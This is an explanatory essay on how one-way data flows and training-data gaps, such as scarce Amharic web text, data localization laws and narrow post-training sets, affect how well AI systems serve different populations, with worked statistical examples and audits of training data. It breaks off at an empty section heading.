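# How one-way data flows shape which populations AI systems serve

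## One-way data flows and the claim about whom AI serves

The people who supply the data that AI systems learn from are often different from the people who use the systems or are judged by them. Researchers disagree about the extent to which a system works better for the people who supplied its data than for everyone else, and much of the evidence is recent.

Two hypothetical nurses put the same question to the same chatbot. One lives in Ohio and writes in English. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technology, found that English was the language of 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify. Many American newspapers, forums, product reviews and medical leaflets are online, so whatever a developer scrapes will include a lot about how people around this nurse talk, what they believe and how their hospitals work. The other nurse lives in Addis Ababa and writes in Amharic,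 which has about 57 million speakers according to *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), a public collection of web text for training multilingual models, holds about 240 million words of Amharic and 1.7 billion of Icelandic. Iceland has roughly 400,000 inhabitants, so the collection has about 4,200 words for every Icelander and four for every Amharic speaker. Amharic packs more into each word, but that cannot account for a thousandfold gap. Amharic is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it.

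Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* that gaps of this kind limit how well AI can serve different groups. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a label psychologists coined in 2010 for the populations that supply most of their experimental subjects. Mihalcea and colleagues use it loosely, because AI's coverage does not exactly match those five traits. Their position paper offers a vision and a reading of the literature, so each part of the claim still needs testing.

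### Three forms of one-way flow

A data flow is one-way when data, or systems built from it, cross a boundary mainly in one direction. The boundary may be a national border, a platform's login page or the line between people with and without internet access.

In the simplest case, a system reaches a population whose data was absent, or nearly absent, from its training. The nurse in Addis Ababa is in roughly this position, and speakers of Tigrinya and Oromo are in a worse one. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, in a range of African languages and used software to check whether each reply was in the language of the prompt. The model replied in Swahili to Swahili prompts, but it frequently failed or fell back on English in Tigrinya, Oromo, Bambara and several other languages whose speakers had contributed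 almost no data.

One-way flows can also extract data from a population that gets little back. Cory (2026), a trade adviser, describes this pattern in Southeast Asia in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. According to Cory, Chinese firms account for about half the value of goods sold through e-commerce and consumer platforms in the region's main economies. Data on their users' purchases, payments and locations feed AI development in China, with no equivalent obligation in return. Cory's evidence, which is mostly about market share and legal powers, makes a good case that the data can reach Chinese developers and the Chinese state, but a weaker one about how much of it has trained any particular model. Cory also concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing set out to collect the data or acquired it incidentally. Extraction can also happen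 within a country. In China, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the gains from selling data go for now to whoever collects or processes the data, and the people whose activity produced it have no clear claim.

A state can also take in foreign data while keeping its own at home. Cory sums up Chinese policy as "control the outflow, expand the inflow", and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff describe it similarly. In health, the Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, finds that China's AI ambitions both push it to pool data internally and reinforce its limits on outside access. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that US firms build training data and sell it to Chinese labs, so the inflow need not involve spying. These are all American sources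 writing about a rival, but the US restricts outflows too. Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China* describes a US rule that puts outbound transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries under national security review.

A walled-off population is a group whose data mostly doesn't reach the developers of the systems it uses, for any reason. The term is relative to the developer, so the same people can be walled off from one developer but not from another. If a Shanghai patient's hospital records stay in China, a developer in California can't obtain them, but one in Beijing may be able to. If that patient uses only Chinese systems, the wall may do them very little harm. It would instead harm people with similar needs elsewhere, such as Chinese speakers abroad, who depend on systems developed outside China.

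### What keeps data out

Law is the most visible barrier. Data localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country, while transfer rules set conditions on sending data to another country or ban it. According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by W. Gregory Voss and Emmanuel Pernot-Leplay*, the United States justifies such laws mainly on grounds of national security, the European Union on grounds of privacy, and China on both. Developers can sometimes get around these laws by training models inside the country, and legislatures can always relax them.

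Censorship acts earlier, by limiting what data exists to be collected. According to staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, after 2020 China cancelled official economic series and banned private estimates that painted an unflattering picture. Even a developer with complete access to the Chinese web would not find those numbers there, and would find a skewed version of the debate about them.

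Closed platforms are a commercial barrier. According to the same staff report, the scarce data in 2026 is held by firms and institutions, since developers have largely exhausted the open web. China's big technology companies hesitate to offer their data even on state exchanges because they regard it as a competitive advantage. A good enough price or licence might change their minds, but it would not remove a statutory barrier.

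Many populations have no digital records to withhold. Mihalcea and colleagues put the share of people with limited or no internet access at 37% of the world, and web scraping misses nearly all of them. Where text does exist, it can come from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 1,320 of them more than half the documents come from Bible websites or from Wikipedia and its sister sites, with Bible websites supplying most of these. A model that learns a language from translated scripture picks up some vocabulary and grammar but very little about how its speakers farm, joke or describe chest pain. Filling this gap requires the slow work of recording and digitizing material and finding what is already online. Common Crawl, whose web archive feeds many training sets, now asks speakers of languages other than English to submit the addresses of sites they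 know.

A community may also refuse to let outsiders train AI on its stories or genomes. Collecting more data is no remedy then, because the community chose the gap. Common Crawl partly accepts this. It holds that content in a language ultimately belongs to the people who speak it, and it obeys the robots exclusion protocol, a convention by which a site's owner tells crawlers to keep out. But the protocol gives a community no way to withhold material collectively, particularly if somebody else has already put it online.

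### How data enter a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and a population can be represented in the data for one stage but missing from the next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an immense number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives and does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers adjust it with sample answers and with ratings that reward some outputs and penalize others. The public uses the resulting chat model, usually inside a larger product with filters, web access and an interface. Training data means all the text, images and records used in these stages.

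Mihalcea and colleagues separate knowledge bias, which comes from pretraining data, from alignment bias, which comes from the preferences built in during post-training. The people behind the two can be quite different. A 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where researchers have long hired people to label data, found that 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India. The figure is old, and the large labs now have other sources of labour, but it still shows how a language could have plenty of text in pretraining while people elsewhere decide what counts as a good answer.

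Problems also arise after training, when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Older hospital scanners, a different dialect or a different mix of diseases can each cause it. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed studies of deployed medical AI and found that accuracy averaged 82.9% in the country or city where developers had built the model and 74.1% elsewhere.

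### Values, defaults, failures, and what it means to serve

Complaints about AI and under-represented groups usually conflate three outcomes: the values a system expresses, its defaults, and its failure modes. Invented vignettes from Mihalcea and colleagues help distinguish them.

An 11-year-old boy in Romania asks an AI system for male role models, and it names the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, citing his significant role in the country's history. The reply reflects a value, or something close to one, because it treats historical importance as a reason for admiration, which few Romanians would do. It could also be called a blunder, since the line between the two is not sharp. A default is what a system supplies when the user has not specified a culture, country or patient group. For example, a woman who sells African bath sponges searches for images of "sponge" and finds one result in a hundred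 that looks like hers. A failure mode is a recurrent kind of error, such as a teaching tool in Canada repeatedly misunderstanding pupils who write in the local French dialect.

These differences affect how easily people can work around the problem. The sponge seller can get past the default by adding a word to her search, though her customers may not think to. Rephrasing won't help the pupils unless they switch languages, and the boy may not notice that anything is wrong.

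"Aligned to serve" a population is equally ambiguous. It could mean that a system shares the population's average opinions, works accurately for those people, or advances their interests. Researchers usually measure the first using the World Values Survey, in which national samples in many countries answer the same questions every few years.

A system can serve people in one of these senses but not in another. A developer could tune a chatbot until its survey answers matched the Ethiopian average and still leave it unable to hold a conversation in Tigrinya. If most people in a district believe that antibiotics cure colds, a chatbot that agrees with them matches their views but harms them. Accuracy can also harm people. According to staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the US government put the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek on a trade blacklist in 2019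 over allegations that its technology enabled human rights violations against Uyghurs and other minorities. If the allegations are true, collecting more Uyghur speech to make such a system more accurate would increase the harm to the speakers.

How accurate a system appears also depends on who sets the test. In another vignette from Mihalcea and colleagues, a developer evaluates a teaching tool on individual achievement and competition, then takes it to Indian villages that prize group work. Its good scores are therefore weak evidence that it helps there.

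### The chain from barrier to harm

The claim that AI serves the populations it learned from is really a chain of three links:

1. A barrier changes the training data.
2. The training data change the model.
3. The model then serves some people worse.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the others, and a break anywhere is enough to defeat the claim in that case.

To show that a barrier changed the data, a researcher has to examine training sets, ideally from before and after the barrier went up. This is nearly impossible for most leading commercial models because developers disclose little, and do so inconsistently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers have to use public collections instead, and even those don't show why a gap exists. Amharic text may be scarce because few people publish in it, because a filter removed pages, or because software mistook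 the language for another. Azime and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on the language-identification tool. Data also gets past barriers, as the sale of American training data to Chinese labs shows.

Testing how data affects a model requires an experiment that trains the same model twice, changes only the data, and compares the results. Most studies offer a correlation instead. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of text that 14 African languages each have in FineWeb2 with GPT-4o's performance in those languages relative to English. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. They call this partial support for their hypothesis and urge caution because they have only 14 data points. Other factors also vary with the amount of text. Amharic has its own script, which models may break up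 badly, and the translation test has known faults in Yoruba. Scarce text may also damage one ability and leave another nearly intact. Although Amharic has only four words of text per speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic almost as well in Amharic as in English, but did markedly worse on translation.

A benchmark alone cannot show whether a weaker model leaves people worse off. That depends on whether they rely on the system, what they use it for, and what they would have used otherwise. In medicine, the standard first step toward finding out is external validation, which means testing a system on people or places that supplied none of its training data. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of published studies, found almost no such testing in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so how well surgical models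 work there is mostly unknown.

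## Why a model's errors and defaults may follow its training data

Developers train a model to minimize its average error on the training data. A group that supplies few of the records has little effect on that average, so a model can do badly on the group and still score well overall.

### Two groups, one average

Let p_g be group g's share of the training data and R_g(f) the average error that a model f makes on that group. Training looks for the f that minimizes

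R(f) = sum over groups of p_g R_g(f).

Suppose a system predicts how far doctors should adjust a drug's standard dose. On a suitable scale, the right adjustment averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and 5% of the records come from group B. Error here means the squared distance between the system's answer and the group's average.

If nothing in the records distinguishes the groups, the model has to give everyone the same answer, c. Its average error is 0.95c² + 0.05(1 − c)², which is lowest at c = 0.05. Group A's error is then 0.0025 and group B's is 0.9025, or 361 times as much, while the overall average is only 0.0475. An answer of 0.5 would give both groups the same error, 0.25, but it would raise the average more than fivefold. If more records were collected in the same proportions, 0.05 would still be the answer with the lowest average error.

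If the records do show who belongs to which group, the model can learn a separate answer for each group. The remaining error comes from estimating each group's average from a limited sample, and roughly equals the variance within the group divided by the group's number of records. With a variance of 1 and 10,000 records in all, that is about 0.0001 for A and 0.002 for B. B's error is still 19 times as large as A's, but both are tiny, so a small share of a very large dataset can be enough.

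Both situations arise with language models. A model can identify a question in Amharic by its script alone, but a question in English could come from Ohio or Lagos. When the user hasn't specified a country, the model has to give everybody the same answer, and its default will be close to what suits the people who wrote most of its training text.

If B supplies no data, the model's answer for B depends entirely on what carries over from A. In the example, the model would answer 0, and B's error would be 1.

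Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a more general formula, in which a group's error is roughly

σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ.

The first term shrinks as the group's own records (n_g) accumulate, the second shrinks as everybody's records (n) accumulate, and δ never shrinks. Because an extra record helps most where records are scarce, neglecting small groups is often inefficient even for a developer who cares only about the average. In the two-answer version of the example, B's best share of the data under the formula is about 19%, nearly four times its share of the population.

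Finding the best mix in practice is harder. Rolf and colleagues tried to estimate it from ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews each. The recommended share for one genre in a later collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the sample.

### When another group's data will do

If the right answer is the same for groups A and B, leaving B out of the data does B no harm. More often the groups share only part of the answer. Suppose the right dose rises with body weight at the same rate in both groups but from different starting points. Records from A then help to estimate the rate for everyone, but estimating B's starting point requires records from B. One group's data can also help the other more than the reverse. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to photographs of skin lesions, images of patients over 55 seemed to help with younger patients, but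 images of younger patients barely helped with older ones. They caution against relying much on the exact estimates.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the training data will affect a model's accuracy on that group. They trained a model to sort red and green handwritten digits into odd and even, then retrained its last layer on datasets of fixed size, varying each group's share from 0 to 100%. Leaving out all the digits of one colour hardly affected accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the digits under five sharply reduced accuracy on those digits. The model's internal representation had to encode which digit was which, but it mostly left out colour because colour is irrelevant to whether a number is odd.

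They hypothesize that a group's share of the data matters to the extent that the model represents the group differently from others. They prove a limited version of this for cases with the same right answer. If the model's representations of two groups are nearly indistinguishable in these cases, meaning that the probability of any event differs between the groups by at most ε, then changing the mix of groups in the retraining data can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

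Medical images fit the pattern fairly well. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the retraining data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the data left out that source. In two larger radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race did little, but balancing it by type of image raised accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points.

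This is good evidence against assuming that every under-represented group needs a larger share of the data, but it is weaker evidence about walled-off populations. Earlier training had already exposed most of the models to some data from each group, although models trained from scratch showed the same pattern with larger effects. The tasks were all yes-or-no classifications. A developer also needs at least some data from a population to measure how differently the model represents it.

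Extra data from elsewhere can hurt. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) combined the intensive-care records of 1,000 patients from one source with those of 1,000 from another and found that adding all the available data does not always help a particular subgroup.

For languages, the most extensive measurements come from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which reports 774 training experiments. The experiments compared models trained on a single language with models trained half on that language and half on another, and measured how much training each needed to predict the first language equally well. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the second language usually made the first harder to learn, especially when their scripts differed. On a scale where zero means the second language neither helps nor hurts,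 pairs with a common script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39.

That looks discouraging for Amharic, which shares its script with only a few other languages. However, these models had 2 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and adding languages hurt larger models less. Longpre and colleagues also measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest. They tested how well the models predicted text, which is weak evidence of what knowledge transfers between languages. A model could plausibly learn the symptoms of meningitis from English and use that knowledge in Amharic, but it could not learn from English what a clinic in Addis Ababa has in stock unless somebody had written that down in English.

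### Errors that more records would not fix

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error on each group into bias, variance and noise, each with a different remedy. Bias, in the statistical sense, arises when a model is too simple to fit a group, and the remedy is a more flexible model. Variance is the instability that comes from learning from a limited sample, so more records reduce it. Noise is the variation that the recorded variables don't explain, and reducing it requires measuring additional variables.

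In the dose example, B's error of 0.9025 is bias if the model is too rigid to use a group label that the records contain. If nobody recorded the group, 0.05 is the best available answer and the error is noise. In that case, adding a column for the group would help B more than adding a million rows.

Noise can also differ between groups for other reasons. Suppose clinics serving B record fewer of the relevant facts, so that B's patients vary around the best possible prediction with a variance of 4, compared with 1 for A's. B's error will stay about four times A's however many such records the developer collects. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs in this way, no model can equalize the groups' errors without either obtaining more information or accepting more bias or variance than the best possible predictor has. In their tests on intensive-care records, the accuracy of death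 predictions for cancer patients differed by as much as 20% between groups.

Wrong labels are a separate problem from unequal noise, although *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers commonly call unequal noise "label bias". Suppose the records systematically understate what B needs, so that a true value of 1 appears as 0.6. Even with unlimited data, the model will predict 0.6. Its real squared error for B is 0.16, but a test that used the same faulty records would show almost none. Chen and colleagues left this kind of error out of their analysis. Rolf and colleagues note that collecting data more thoroughly is unlikely, on its own, to fix faults in what the data measure.

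Training a model to predict the wrong thing does similar damage. A hospital might train a model to predict spending because spending is easier to measure than illness. The model will then rate people who can't afford treatment as healthy, and adding more of them to the data will only reinforce the error.

Opening a border or a closed platform would not remove this unfairness, because none of it comes from people missing from the data. One-way flows can still produce wrong labels when outsiders judge which answers are good for a population, and counting that population's records would not reveal those errors.

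### What reweighting can and cannot do

A developer who can't get more of B's records can make the existing ones count for more. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies each record's error by its group's share of the target population divided by the group's share of the data.

Giving A and B equal weight in the version with one answer moves the best answer from 0.05 to 0.5. B's error falls from 0.9025 to 0.25, and A's rises from 0.0025 to 0.25. That may well be fairer, but reweighting only moves error from one group to the other, because the model still has a single answer for both.

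Weights also make the estimate less stable. Estimating that midpoint from 9,500 records of A and 500 of B gives a sampling variance of about 0.0005, compared with 0.0001 from 5,000 records of each. If B had only five records, its estimated average would have a variance of 0.2 at any weight, and the estimate for the whole population would reflect those five people's quirks. If B had no records, weighting could not add it to the estimate.

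On five datasets, Rolf and colleagues tested importance weighting and a related method that minimizes the error of the worst-off group. The methods helped most when one group was nearly absent, but they helped less than a better mix of data would have. Weighting had little effect on two of the datasets and increased the error on the book reviews. The related method did better than weighting on both image tasks.

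A further difficulty is that weighting some training examples more heavily may have little lasting effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but it largely vanished after many passes through the data. This is probably because a network with enough capacity eventually classifies every training example correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift between groups. Some forms of regularization, which penalize extreme solutions, restored part of the effect.

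*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with a related warning in 2000 that unweighted training is already the best choice in large samples if the model can represent the true relationship. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when weighting the loss still helps. It is unclear how far any of this applies to pretraining, since language models don't usually fit all their text perfectly.

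Giving a language more weight in pretraining often means repeating its documents. In the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted, each repetition adds less than the last, so the total benefit levels off at a fixed multiple of the original text. Their results for Hindi and Swahili show these diminishing returns. Federated averaging, which merges models trained separately at several sites, is similarly limited to the sites that take part.

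### How a 60% view becomes the only answer

Opinions have no correct value, so a developer might settle for a model that reproduces the spread of views. Suppose 60% of the people behind the training data hold view X and 40% hold view Y, and the model learns those probabilities exactly. The output then depends on decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into words. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so every user gets X. The most likely option doesn't need a majority. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most likely word has a probability of 0.45 and greedy decoding selects it at every step.

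Chatbots often choose at random according to the probabilities instead, partly because greedy decoding produces flat, repetitive text. Random draws would produce Y 40% of the time if post-training didn't change the probabilities, but it usually does.

In one common kind of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce what raters prefer, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the ideal result of this training when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives that answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β).

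They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if both views start out equally likely, a 60–40 split becomes 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and X appears 98% of the time. In Slocum and colleagues' example, a view with 80% support appears 99.9999% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the top answer takes all the probability. A population that supplies 5% of the raters and disagrees with the rest would almost never see its view in the model's answers, even when those answers are drawn at random.

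Real training may stop short of this ideal, and some sharpening is useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement was probably error, which a majority vote removes. But the training method cannot distinguish a careless rater from one who holds different values.

A model may have learned a view that never appears in its answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 trials, yet described the 70–30 split correctly when asked for it. On 100 American survey questions, the model's direct estimates were about twice as close to the real results as totals from simulated respondents. In three families of small open models, the chat model reproduced requested proportions worse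 than its base model, although the base models weren't reliable either.

Heavy one-sided training also makes a model worse at expressing the suppressed view when users ask for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of cultural values such as individualism versus collectivism. Under the simplest training method, the favoured side soon became the default on nearly all test questions. With more training, the models also got worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer expressed it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take that side. Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided on purpose, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims, though it can also narrow the cultural content of answers.

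### When badly served users leave

Many services retrain on data from their own users, and people who get poor results may leave and stop contributing data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that this can make an initially fair system unfair.

In the simplest case, two groups of equal size have right answers of −1 and 1. The best single answer is 0, with a squared error of 1 for each group. Suppose the fraction of users who stay after each round is e^(−error), here about 37%, and equal numbers of newcomers join each group. If chance changes the split to 51–49, the best answer shifts by 0.02 towards the larger group, and 38.3% of that group stays, compared with 35.3% of the smaller one. The service retrains on the remaining users and the newcomers, the answer shifts again, and the imbalance grows by about a tenth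 per round at first. Eventually the answer settles close to one group's right answer. This feedback loop depends on how strongly users react to errors and how much helping one group hurts the other. If the model can serve both groups well, a small imbalance need not grow.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested an autocomplete tool on tweets in African American English and standard American English. They trained versions on different mixes of the two and had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers retype tweets with them, then say whether they would keep using the tool. Training that protected the worst-off users raised the share of the minority-dialect group who would stay from 70% to 85%. The experiment makes the loop plausible, but Hashimoto and colleagues did not observe it. They simulated departures from the workers' survey answers, and they assigned the workers to dialects instead of recruiting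 people who wrote in them.

Later work has mostly extended the mathematics. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats retaining every group as a control problem, and assumes that users' chance of staying rises in proportion to the model's accuracy. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform whose population starts out balanced but drifts to a stable state in which one group is a small fraction of users.

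Evidence from real use covers only part of the loop in which poor service reduces use and lower use makes later models worse. Using data from 147 countries, the Microsoft AI for Good Research Lab (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimated that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower where low-resource languages prevail, after adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age. This is consistent with people using AI less when it serves them badly, but a comparison between countries can't rule out other causes, and it doesn't show that lower use made later models worse. Chatbots also learn from books and web pages, so losing users cuts off only part of their data. Some people can't opt out of a system that serves them badly. For example, a patient whose hospital uses a poor diagnostic model will keep supplying records to it, and the harm will continue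 without any drop in use that the developer could notice.

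## Audits of training data: who is in and who is missing

In the formulas above, a group's error depends on its share of the data or on how many records it supplies. An auditor has to choose a unit before measuring either, and the results vary widely with that choice. English accounts for about 20% of web pages by one estimate and about half of websites by another.

### Languages on the web

W3Techs estimates that about half of websites are in English, counting each site once regardless of how many pages it has. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) counts documents instead. In its sample of 100,000 longer documents from Common Crawl, 43.0% were in English, 9.8% in Russian, 6.4% in German and 4.1% in Chinese. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates that 20.1% of all web pages are in English, 19.0% in Chinese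 and 3.8% in Hindi. Among the million most visited sites, it puts Chinese at 2.8% and Hindi at 0.75%.

The Common Crawl figure is probably the most relevant to AI, because developers can train only on pages that a crawler has reached. Chinese pages seem especially hard to reach from outside China, and the country's open web is shrinking.

The shares look much more lopsided when compared with speaker numbers. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a software-generated compilation of public sources, lists page shares from a 2026 crawl. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages, while Amharic has about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046%. (The figure of 57 million given earlier for Amharic presumably includes second-language speakers.) If pages were spread in proportion to the world's population, Gujarati would have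 about 60 times as many and Amharic about 90 times as many. The 1.7 billion in the title is rough because the compilation gives traceable speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages and language codes it covers.

FineWeb2, the multilingual collection with four words of Amharic per speaker, has similar gaps between other languages. According to *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), it holds 93.5 billion bytes of Bengali and 43.8 billion of Estonian. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers and Estonian about 1.1 million, so the collection has fewer than 500 bytes per Bengali speaker and about 40,000 per Estonian speaker. The gap is even larger when measured in letters, because computers normally store a Bengali letter in three bytes and most Estonian letters in one. Swahili, a common language across much of East Africa, has less text in the collection than Basque.

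Language rankings can also change with the unit of measurement. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, counts FineWeb2 by document and finds similar shares for Russian (13.3%) and Mandarin (12.7%). In bytes, Russian has more than twice as much text as Mandarin. All these counts rely on software to identify each page's language. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) offers a new test of how well such software works on web text in 109 languages.

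### From the crawl to the training mix

Developers rarely keep the web's mix of languages in their training data, and some increase the share of English. *MrBERT* (2026), a family of models for analysing text, was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 4.1 trillion (67%) were English.

Other developers deliberately narrow the gaps. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), another model for analysing text, gives English 47.5% of the first training stage and 29.8% of the last. It divides the rest in proportion to the square root of the amount of text available in each language, so a language with 10,000 times as much text as another gets only 100 times the share. In the first stage Russian gets 4.7% and Yiddish 0.05%, a 94-fold gap, which implies that the collection holds roughly 9,000 times as much Russian as Yiddish. *Apertus* kept only 10% or 33% of the documents in 20 large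 languages. A count of the raw collection would therefore understate the share of small languages in the text used to train these models.

The makers of the leading commercial models publish almost nothing about the makeup of their training data. Takase and Honda tried to infer the language mix by having several open models generate 100,000 passages each without a prompt, then identifying the languages. English made up 73% of the output from Alibaba's Qwen 3, 75% from Google's Gemma 3 and 92% from Meta's Llama 3.1. Qwen 3's output was 23% Chinese and only 0.4% Japanese.

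Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, for which Meta had published each language's share of the training data. The rank correlation between the real and estimated shares was 0.77 for one version and 0.80 for a larger one. This is decent evidence that the method ranks languages roughly correctly, but it doesn't validate the percentages, since a model could generate English more often than English appeared in its training data. The method also works less well on models after post-training. Companies rarely release the base models behind their leading chatbots, so outsiders can't easily apply the method to the systems most people use.

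### Countries

Counting training data by language groups English from Lagos with English from Ohio, so it misses any bias towards American English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six pretraining collections, from novels to web crawls, for this bias.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to sort web text by place. They looked for clues to a region in the web addresses of all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, but could place only 25.6% of the documents. One reason is that 55% of the addresses in a 2025 crawl by Common Crawl are on generic domains such as .com, which name no country. This probably also explains why the largest group they found was English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. American sites mostly use .com, so many American pages must be among those they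 couldn't place.

The labels are also unreliable. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of them with the server's location and the locale the page declares. Even among the most confident labels, 41% matched the declared locale and 22% matched the server's country. They recommend treating the labels as weak clues and warn against reading them as the location of authors or readers.

An audit's sampling can also make data look missing when it isn't. In earlier versions of the audit by Al Ghussin and colleagues, the Caribbean seemed to have no documents on any of the 14 cultural topics they looked for, because their sample cut English text about fiftyfold and the Caribbean's web pages are largely in English. In the full collection, every region had at least 50 documents on every topic. That is still a small number, and the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. They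 found 546 documents in total for Chichewa text from Malawi.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audited five large sets of captioned images. The United States ranked first in four of them, with between 14% and 21% of the images that could be tied to a country. Iceland ranked first in the fifth, with 10%. Because Iceland has only about 400,000 people, its share is more likely to come from tourists' photographs or faulty tagging than from residents' pictures.

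Automated country tags on research datasets are unreliable because a paper may mention a country without having any data from it. Human reviewers checked 400 records for *AtlasNLP* (2026), an atlas of language datasets by country, and rejected 187 of the country assignments. A revised procedure removed 177 of those errors.

### Cultural content before and after pretraining

A text's language and place of origin are weak evidence of what it contains. A page in Swahili from Kenya may be a telephone manual. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, looked for cultural content directly. They had Cohere's model Command A tag 5.6 million items from ten open datasets. The tags recorded whether an item had cultural content, what kind, which place it concerned, its subject and, for data from later training stages, the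 user's task. A request for help with a formal email to a boss in Korea counted as cultural, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not.

Cultural content appeared in 65% of the documents sampled from CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining collection of web text. The share was far lower in three widely used post-training sets: Dolci Instruct, used to train models to follow instructions; UltraFeedback, used to train them on which answers people or other models prefer; and OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems.

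| Share of items with cultural content | CulturaX | Dolci Instruct | UltraFeedback | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 65% | 12% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Medicine | 30% | 6% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |

Sahu and colleagues' totals show a large drop in cultural share after pretraining. They don't quite fit the steady narrowing from stage to stage that the paper describes, because UltraFeedback has a larger cultural share than Dolci Instruct, which comes earlier in training.

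A little over half of the fall in cultural share, from 65% in CulturaX to 12% in Dolci Instruct, comes from a change in the mix of subjects, and the rest happened within subjects. Mathematics accounts for 42% of the tagged items in Dolci Instruct and 89% in OpenThoughts, but for less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample. If each subject had kept its cultural share from CulturaX, the mix of subjects in Dolci Instruct would have produced an overall share of about 35%.

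Some of that remainder may be an artefact. Command A processed whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the post-training sets, on the assumption that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer. A long web page has much more room than a one-line prompt for a passing mention of a holiday or a currency. Checking only prompts can also miss cultural answers to prompts that name no culture. A prompt asking what to serve at a wedding names none, but answering it requires assuming one, and this is how defaults get into a model.

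The 65% also depends on how Sahu and colleagues drew the sample. They took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so the figure doesn't describe CulturaX as a whole or the mix that any particular model trained on.

### How far to trust a model's tags

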